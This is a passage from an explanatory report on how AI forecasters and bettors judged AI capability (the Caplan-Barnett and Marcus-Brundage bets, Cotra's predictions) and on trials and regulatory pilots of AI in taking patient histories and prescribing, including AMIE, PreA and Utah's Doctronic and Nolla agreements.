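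Gates may also have misjudged how capable OpenAI's models already were. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it was probably already training the model when he set the challenge. According to OpenAI's technical report, even GPT-3.5 scored a 4 on this exam, where a 3 usually counts as a pass, so a bare pass did not require the breakthrough Gates had asked for.

### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

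Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, put money on his forecast. ChatGPT had got a D on his autumn 2022 labour economics exam, and he doubted that AI would soon do much better. He wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, disagreed, and Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, published the terms in January 2023:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam once.
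- Caplan grades the answers as if a student had written them. If the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six, he owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes him $500.
- Barnett can appeal against an unfair grade or a flawed exam to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an older one. If he throws out more than four, the bet is off.

Barnett paid his $500 in advance, and Caplan's heirs keep it if either man dies before they settle. The rules for settling the bet are unusually complete. Their weakness is that Caplan marks the exams, though the right of appeal helps.

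GPT-4 came out two months later, and a reader ran the same exam through it. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which was above the 60 needed for an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. GPT-4 got full marks on both true-or-false questions about what an economist had argued. On the other four true-or-false questions, which required more economic reasoning, it got 21 points out of 40. In one, the government begins licensing car mechanics without improving their work. Licensing reduces the number of mechanics, so their wages should rise, but GPT-4 said this was not guaranteed.

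Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and equal numbers of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As out of six is 7 in 64, or 11%. After seeing the result, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10% to 15%, which implies an 85% to 90% chance for Barnett. An AI would need about a 90% chance of an A on each exam to make Barnett that likely to win.

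Caplan briefly suspected that GPT-4 had seen his answers online. He then gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before, and it got the highest score in the class, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. But in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, an economist at the University of Rochester gave it nine questions from recent final exams, and it scored 4 out of 90.

A reader of Caplan's original post had objected to his use of base rates, writing that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that changes the world. The Brier score barely penalizes this approach. If a forecaster gives each of 20 technologies a 5% chance of success and one succeeds, the average score is an excellent 0.05.

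Barnett had taken the other side in an earlier bet, when he and a colleague offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones, including a score above 80% on every MMLU subject, would happen by 2026. A prediction market later put their chance of winning at 8%, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

### Gary Marcus, Miles Brundage and ten tasks

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the tasks. Some are things most adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Others include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing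 an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human help.

The loser of the bet gives money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage loses. At these odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

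Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. Three of them call for prize-winning work, so AI must do at least one of those three for him to win, even if it does everything else. Judges whom both men accept will decide the bet, and they have broad discretion. They can count a task that no system has attempted if they think AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

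In September 2026, Marcus, one of the bettors, wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". This seems too low. One task is to convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and AI agents had by then produced computer-checked proofs that settled more than a dozen open questions. A judge might want to see the exact test, though, which is converting 20 papers from different fields without a failure. But Marcus can be wrong about several tasks and still win the bet comfortably.

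### Ajeya Cotra's ten predictions

In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. They came in pairs: an easier task to which she gave about an 80% chance and a harder one to which she gave about 20%. She scored them in August, with help from two AI models, on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Task | Chance given | Status in August 2026 |
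|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | 20% | Not done |
| Make a passable two-hour visual novel | 80% | Probably done |
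| Make an excellent text game or visual novel | 20% | Not done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Write a paper that a top mathematics or computer science venue could publish | 20% | Unclear |

Cotra's last prediction was that AI would "write a paper". When AI began settling open problems that summer, she assumed that it had written a publishable one. Several people then told her that AI agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper by themselves. She felt that AI had passed the test "in spirit" anyway, because she had been thinking mainly about the mathematics.

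AI seemed able to do each step of planning the birthday party, such as sending invitations and ordering a cake, but Cotra knew of no case in which it had done the whole job. It might work if someone spent more time and money on the software than they would want to spend on a child's party. Cotra didn't specify whether that would count, so this prediction is unclear too.

These two verdicts make a big difference to her score. Assuming AI manages the four-minute video by December and nothing else changes, counting the party as done but not the paper would mean that all ten predictions went the way she thought more likely, for an average Brier score of 0.04. Counting the paper but not the party would raise it to 0.16. Cotra concludes that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes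 them easier for AI.

### Were forecasters always too slow?

There is strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI on exams and similar tests, but there are exceptions. More than 400 people took part in a survey about AI progress in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, one of the project's staff came tenth overall but expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Two colleagues were too optimistic about RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. Both tests are scored automatically, so clear measures of success don't by themselves make AI improve faster than people expect.

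Some forecasts were wrong only because of their deadline. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast with a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof came just over eight months after the deadline, so the forecast counts as wrong and has a Brier score of 0.36. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He underestimated the pace of progress, and his score is 0.86.

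The clearest cases of excessive optimism involve jobs. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026. The only one it judged correct was about a test result, a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The four failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are too few to support a general rule, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones. But the difference makes sense, because a model can take an exam on the day it is released, while a hospital has to decide what to do about all of a radiologist's duties, including those no exam covers.

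Company leaders have tended to predict progress too early, though Todd thinks only slightly, since what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Elon Musk has been further off. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars each time, and Musk did not respond.

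## Trials of AI taking a patient's first history

Researchers have tested how well AI models interview patients, first with actors and then with people who were ill, because exam scores can't measure this.

A first encounter has several parts, and a text chat can reach only some of them:

| Part of the encounter | What an AI can do by text chat |
|---|---|
| Eliciting the complaint | All of it, if the patient can put the problem into words |
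| Choosing the next question | All of it |
| Noticing danger signs | Only those the patient mentions, so not blue lips or a confused manner |
| Examining the body | Very little, such as asking the patient to press on a sore spot and describe the pain |
| Listing possible diagnoses | All of it, but without findings from an examination |
| Deciding what to do | Recommend tests and treatment, which someone else must order |
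| Taking responsibility | None of it, since this depends on the law and the clinic |

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that in some settings doctors make 60% to 80% of diagnoses from the history alone.

Many studies of medical AI skip the first two parts. A clinician or researcher gathers the facts beforehand, and the model helps a doctor interpret them. These studies test AI as an assistant, so they can't show whether it would ask the right questions if it saw the patient first.

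### AMIE and the patient actors

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google trained AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a model for medical conversations. The team had about 89,000 transcripts of real visits, but these were full of slang and interruptions and left out many illnesses. So they also trained AMIE on simulated conversations in which it played both patient and doctor. It also acted as a moderator, which decided when the conversation was over, and a critic, which was given the correct diagnosis and gave the doctor feedback. Each round of simulation produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

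The researchers then compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in a test much like the abandoned Step 2 Clinical Skills exam. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. For each scenario, an actor had one text chat with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actors rated the conversations, and three specialists rated each conversation, diagnosis and plan.

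The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. (The 2024 version of the paper, with 149 scenarios, gives 28 and 24.) AMIE's first diagnosis was also correct more often than the doctors'. The specialists found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the doctors made things up, or in how often they sent patients for more urgent care when they should have.

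To find out where AMIE's advantage came from, the researchers gave it the transcripts of the doctors' chats and asked for a diagnosis. It did about as well as it had with its own chats, and better than the doctors who had held them. AMIE was therefore about as good as the doctors at getting information from patients and better at interpreting it, which is the part of the encounter that most resembles an exam question.

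Doctors rarely interview patients by typing, so the format favoured AMIE. Actors are also easier to interview than most patients, because they know their symptoms from a script. In a separate simulation, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had poor English. The trial gives some support to the LessWrong forecast that chatbots would diagnose better than nearly all doctors in 2024, but it compares AMIE with the average of 20 doctors and doesn't show how many of them AMIE beat.

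### What video adds

In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed the objection about typing by building a version of AMIE that talks with patients and watches them on a video call. They compared it with ten doctors who also used video but kept their own cameras off, because AMIE has no face. Across 100 new scenarios with actors, AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%.

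AMIE scored 72% for guiding patients through a physical examination, compared with 39% for the doctors, who often asked questions instead. In one test for muscle weakness, the patient holds out both arms with the palms up while AMIE checks whether one arm drifts downwards.

The researchers also ran the scenarios with AMIE in a text chat. AMIE's overall score was 75% in text and 83% on video, mainly because video let it observe and examine patients, but its diagnoses were about equally accurate in both. The comparison may understate the value of seeing a patient, because an actor can imitate a limp but not jaundice. AMIE misses a lot on video. In automated tests it scored 3% on nystagmus (rapid, involuntary eye movements) and 24% on tremors. In one consultation the patient moved the wrong knee and AMIE didn't notice.

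### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a text version of AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, they recruited adults with urgent appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston, part of the academic hospital Beth Israel Deaconess. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the problem, summarised the answers for the patient to correct, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

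Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who had only a phone. Of the 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat and 98 saw a doctor. Two had to drop out because they wanted help with a different problem from the one on their booking, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health.

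A doctor watched every chat live on a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. Seven doctors took turns, and they had instructions to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

- The patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else.
- The chat was causing the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

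No supervisor stopped a chat, but three times a supervisor added or corrected something during the chat or just after it. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, 100 in a row would still go without a stop about one time in 20. No patient in the study went on to emergency care, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would recognise someone who needed it.

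Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggested diagnoses read the patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched it in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 73 cases (74%) and among its first seven in 88 (90%). A very close answer counted as a match.

These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on the judgement of doctors who may have read AMIE's list first. AMIE was somewhat less accurate for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but its accuracy was still high, so the list's possible influence on doctors probably doesn't explain most of the result.

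AMIE also wrote a plan of tests, treatment and follow-up for each patient, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw. Other doctors compared these plans with the ones the patients' own doctors had made, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but rated the human doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE kept more diagnoses open, which would cost more to investigate, because it had no medical records and could not examine anyone.

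The comparison favored the patients' doctors, who had AMIE's transcript as well as their own findings. The evaluators could also often tell the plans apart. They guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The patients' doctors mostly liked the system. Doctors who had read AMIE's material called it helpful in 33 of 44 survey responses and somewhat harmful in one. In interviews, doctors compared the transcripts to the work of a third-year medical student, while the supervisors described AMIE as a "resident-level tool", which implies at least two more years of training.

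The study took place at one site. It had no comparison group of patients who saw their doctor without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' care. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study and employs many of its authors. Adam Rodman, one of the two doctors who judged whether AMIE's suggestions matched the final diagnosis, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study.

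AMIE has reached the task threshold for history-taking with actors. The Boston study doesn't show that it has done so with real patients, because nobody compared AMIE's histories with histories that doctors took from the same patients.

### Why people with chatbots did worse than the chatbots

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health do so without a doctor's supervision and lead the conversation themselves. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots' advice on when to seek care, 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

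In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of use with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a scenario written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They had to name conditions that might explain it and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had help from a different model. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

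The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. According to the paper's abstract, both results were no better than the control group's. The participants who used the models were clearly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named a relevant condition in up to about 48% of cases.

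The models named conditions correctly 94.9% of the time on their own, and people using them scored about a third of that. These are the figures usually quoted, but choosing what to do matters more to a patient. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, and people using them did worse, but by a much smaller margin.

Part of the problem was that participants left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read in detail, 16 began with only some of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. This helps explain why the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario.

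An even larger loss came after the models had named the right condition. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per chat, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

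The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Doctors can also gain little from a model's good answers. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had a language model solved diagnostic problems only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. The study tested AI as an assistant, so it doesn't show how well AI would interview a patient.

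Two common ways of testing medical AI did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while the people using them scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. This is a reason for caution about systems that developers test mainly on simulated patients.

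### Do newer models solve the problem?

All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests, but were unsure whether the people using them would do better too.

Some evidence suggests that the newest models are less sensitive to how patients express themselves. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) covers 115,200 requests to eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and finds that a patient's way of speaking doesn't change the diagnosis. If that holds outside the study, two people who describe the same kind of haemorrhage differently should now get the same advice. But every request included a description of the complaint and the history of the illness, so the study doesn't show what happens when a patient leaves out an important symptom.

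*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions and were on average about 28% more accurate, counting an answer as accurate if its first five diagnoses included the right one. Whether the chatbot asked standard medical questions or chose its own made no significant difference.

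The user-led version was Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions. The other versions differed from it in how they conducted the interview, so the improvement came from better interviewing rather than a newer model.

The AI's diagnoses were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same transcripts, although the doctors could not ask their own questions. The researchers could check the AI's answers only for the 9% of participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and some of those reports may have been mistaken.

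Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in Bean's study largely to information that participants omitted or misreported. A chatbot that asks good questions can fix that. But Bean's figures suggest that more of the drop came after the model had named the right condition, and the Fitbit study didn't measure whether users understood the chatbot's list or acted on it sensibly.

Researchers also disagree about how well newer systems judge urgency. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which the service underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly attributes these errors to an exam-like format that did not allow clarifying questions. That explanation is plausible for borderline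 cases, and the Fitbit results support it, but it is weaker for emergencies that were already clear from the description.

### The largest trial with a comparison group

Every patient in the Boston and Fitbit studies had an AI interview. The largest randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 to compare patients who did and did not have one before a consultation appears to be *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 2,138 people at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot called PreA by themselves, use it with help from staff, or go straight to a specialist. The analysis includes 2,069 of them. PreA asked about the patient's history and wrote a report, which one of 111 specialists read just before the visit.

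| Average time in minutes | PreA without help | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient chats with PreA | 3.51 | none |
| Specialist reads the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Specialist sees the patient | 3.14 | 4.41 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA. The specialists saved about 1.1 minutes per patient, or 24%, after counting the time they spent reading reports. Patients spent about two minutes more in total, but they rated communication with the doctor higher (3.99 out of 5, against 3.44). Patients who used PreA on their own did as well as those who had help. This contrasts with Bean's results, but PreA led the conversation and a specialist interpreted the findings, so patients did not have to choose between diagnoses.

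Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the control group's reports. The control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have been more useful. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI interviews, points out that PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests. The trial therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the history.

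It also does not show whether PreA's diagnoses were right. They agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%, and in the rest the specialist had not recorded a diagnosis. The specialists had read PreA's suggestions first, which could have influenced them, although the researchers found no systematic difference between notes written with and without PreA. The main outcomes were consultation time and ratings by patients and doctors, but a shorter visit could be worse if the doctor missed something.

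Before the trial, the researchers also trained a version of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics, which made it worse. In tests with simulated patients, this version failed to give a diagnosis in 30% of cases and picked up the local doctors' unfriendly tone. Matching the average doctor in these clinics would have been a poor target for an AI.

The time savings may not carry over to other countries. Patients in China often go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information. A family doctor who already knows the patient would probably learn less from PreA's report.

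## Predictions and pilots of AI seeing patients without a doctor

In the Boston and Chinese trials, a doctor saw each patient after the AI finished. Some companies and forecasters expect AI to make that visit unnecessary, at least for simple problems. One of the best-known attempts to do this began before large language models could hold a useful conversation.

### Babylon and the British GP exam

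In June 2018 the London company Babylon Health announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions modelled on the exam for British general practitioners (GPs). The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. The system used a map of diseases, symptoms and risk factors to estimate how likely each illness was, and was not a language model.

The company said this showed that anyone, rich or poor, could have free health advice as good as a practising doctor's. It already ran an NHS service called GP at Hand, whose patients could check their symptoms with a chatbot and talk to a GP by video.

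The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, rejected the comparison. Babylon had taken some of its questions from revision materials, which don't necessarily match the range or standard of the real exam. (The American examiners made much the same objection to ChatGPT's scores five years later.) Babylon had also used only questions about diagnosis, while the real paper covers statistics and running a practice as well. Trainees also had to pass workplace assessments and a separate exam with actors as patients. The college predicted that an app might support a GP but would never replace one.

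Babylon published a second test, in which its AI and seven doctors diagnosed 100 written cases. The AI was correct in about 80% of cases, and the doctors' scores ranged from 64% to 94%. In *The Lancet*, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong objected that the symptoms had been typed in by doctors rather than by the patients the product was for, and that one weak doctor had skewed the comparison in Babylon's favour. Bean and colleagues have since shown how much patients leave out, which makes the first objection look even stronger.

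Babylon listed its shares in New York in 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. By the end of August 2023, its American business had collapsed, and its British business had gone into administration, a form of insolvency, and found a buyer for about £500,000. Most of Babylon's revenue came from American contracts that paid it a fixed sum per patient to cover the cost of care, and it lost money on them. Diagnostic accuracy had little to do with the company's failure. Babylon never replaced its doctors with AI, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the AI could have done their job.

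### Did Altman's forecast come true?

In March 2021 Sam Altman predicted in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that "computer programs that can think" would be reading legal documents and giving medical advice within five years. An Indie Hackers forum discussion, *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), quotes the prediction on 17 March, so the five years ended in mid-March 2026. Altman gave no probability and didn't say how good the advice had to be or whether a doctor could check it.

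*Sam Altman*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an archive of failed predictions, marks the forecast as wrong on the grounds that no AI reliably does these things "at professional standard without human oversight". Altman's sentence contains neither condition. The entry also gives the due date as 2025, a year too early, and counts the lack of AI on assembly lines against him, although he had forecast assembly-line work for the next decade.

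The forecast was largely correct if read loosely. People can give medical advice without a licence, and by 2026 about a third of American adults had used a chatbot for health information. In 2023, GPT-4 had worked through a file of legal documents in its bar exam test. No tracker could settle whether these programs "can think".

The looser reading seems closer to what Altman wrote, but most readers care more about the stricter one, and by that standard he was too early. When the five years ended, an AI in Utah was recommending prescription renewals under a new state programme, but a doctor was approving every one.

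### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign agreements that each suspend state rules for one company and one product, if the agency that enforces those rules also signs. The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, which offers free AI health chats and $39 video visits with doctors. Its terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The service went live around the start of 2026.

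A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due.
4. If the answers fit the guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy. If they don't, or if the records conflict, a doctor takes over.

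The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports a price of $4 and 191 permitted drugs.

Most of the drugs are common ones for needs such as blood pressure, cholesterol, depression and contraception, but the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A mistake with either can cause a stroke or serious bleeding. The state later removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

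In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. In the third, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The first phase originally covered 250 patients in total. It now covers 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

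This is a large improvement, because under the old rule the AI could have qualified to work alone by renewing allergy tablets and then renewed blood thinners without a doctor's approval. If the groups are the nine or so classes in the drug list, doctors will have to approve more than 2,000 renewals before the AI can work alone on all of them.

### What the renewal data show

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic was still in the first phase. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and where the AI and its supervising doctors had disagreed, the risk to the patient was at most "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to break the system had found weaknesses, though the office thought these weaknesses were unlikely to harm ordinary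 users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) gives later, more specific figures. Doctors agreed with the AI's recommendations in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. If both percentages refer to the same cases, the second review settled two-thirds of the disagreements in the AI's favor. That is a good result for Doctronic, but the AI's grade depends on which review counts. The agreement lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no target. Under the 95% target that Utah later used for another company, Doctronic would fail on the first figure and pass on the second.

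Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, argues that agreement measures whether the AI follows the protocol, not whether patients avoid harm. A single agreement percentage also combines two mistakes with very different consequences. Refusing a safe renewal delays the patient by a call to a doctor, while approving a dangerous one may put the patient in hospital.

Doctronic's application to the state cited a study of 500 online urgent-care visits, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts examined the cases where the diagnoses differed and preferred the AI's answer in 36.1% of them. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The plans also agreed much more often than the diagnoses, which is odd, although many minor illnesses call for the same treatment.

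### Why doctors wanted the pilot suspended

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. Patients who renew without that check could spend months or years on the wrong treatment. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

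The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that practising clinicians had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They offered to let the board help review the data and future proposals, and the board has since set up a working group on AI.

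The state's first reason addresses only part of the board's objection. The board was worried about renewals without a doctor's approval, and the pilot is meant to determine whether to allow them. But the state was right that suspending the first phase would have done little to protect patients and would have stopped the collection of evidence about the later phases.

The American Medical Association also objected, warning that removing doctors' input "poses serious risks", according to the news digest The Gentle Light.

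Doctronic argues for its AI by comparing it with the care available without it. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and patients who run out of medicine while waiting for a renewal may stop taking it. The company also claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the AI's questions could be a more careful check than many patients get now.

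The board is therefore comparing the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each renewal, while Doctronic is comparing it with one who clicks "approve" between appointments. Both kinds of doctor exist, and a trial could compare how patients fare with the AI and with their usual clinic. Utah's benchmarks instead mostly cover agreement with doctors, requests for a human and customer satisfaction, though the state plans to collect health outcomes later.

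Politicians have presented the pilot as something milder than replacing doctors. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind it, described the principle as "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. That fits the first phase well, but in the third phase at least 90% of renewals would go out without a doctor looking at them.

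### A first prescription for acne

Under Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, announced on 5 October 2026, Nolla's AI can diagnose acne in a new patient and issue the first prescription. The company describes this as a first for a US state. It goes further than renewing a prescription, which isn't a first encounter because a doctor has already made the original decision.

The patient, who must be an adult in Utah, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The process takes 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), and prices start at $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes birth defects. It must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding,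 or who have severe acne or certain other conditions.

Nolla's stages resemble Doctronic's, but with fewer patients:

| Doctors' involvement | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (first prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each prescription in advance | 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
| Review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
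| Review a sample | 5–10% a month | 10% a month |

Accounts of Nolla's later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The table gives the state's and the company's figures.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. If the first stage started on 5 October 2026, Nolla's AI could begin prescribing without advance approval on 2 November at the earliest, and doctors could switch to reviewing samples on 28 December at the earliest. Each step requires the state's written permission, at least 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events.

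One hundred patients are too few to test these targets reliably. If doctors would agree with the AI 92% of the time in the long run, it would still have an 18% chance of reaching the 95% target on its first 100 prescriptions. An AI with a true rate of 96%, the figure Nolla reports from its earlier cases, would have a 21% chance of missing the target. The test of safety is even weaker. If one patient in 100 suffered serious harm on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no serious harm in 100 patients, and acne creams should cause serious harm much less often than that.

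The low risk is the reason for starting with acne, and it's a sensible one, though it also limits what a success would prove. A good result would support AI prescribing for other mild conditions visible on camera, but it wouldn't help much in predicting how an AI would handle a patient with chest pain.

Even so, Nolla's second stage comes closer than any AMIE trial to replacing a first visit. In Brodeur and colleagues' trial, one doctor watched every chat and another was waiting to see the patient. A Nolla patient with mild acne could get treatment without meeting a clinician, although they can message a doctor at any time. It is debatable whether this crosses a role threshold, since the AI takes over one kind of appointment and not a dermatologist's whole job.

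### Who answers for a mistake?

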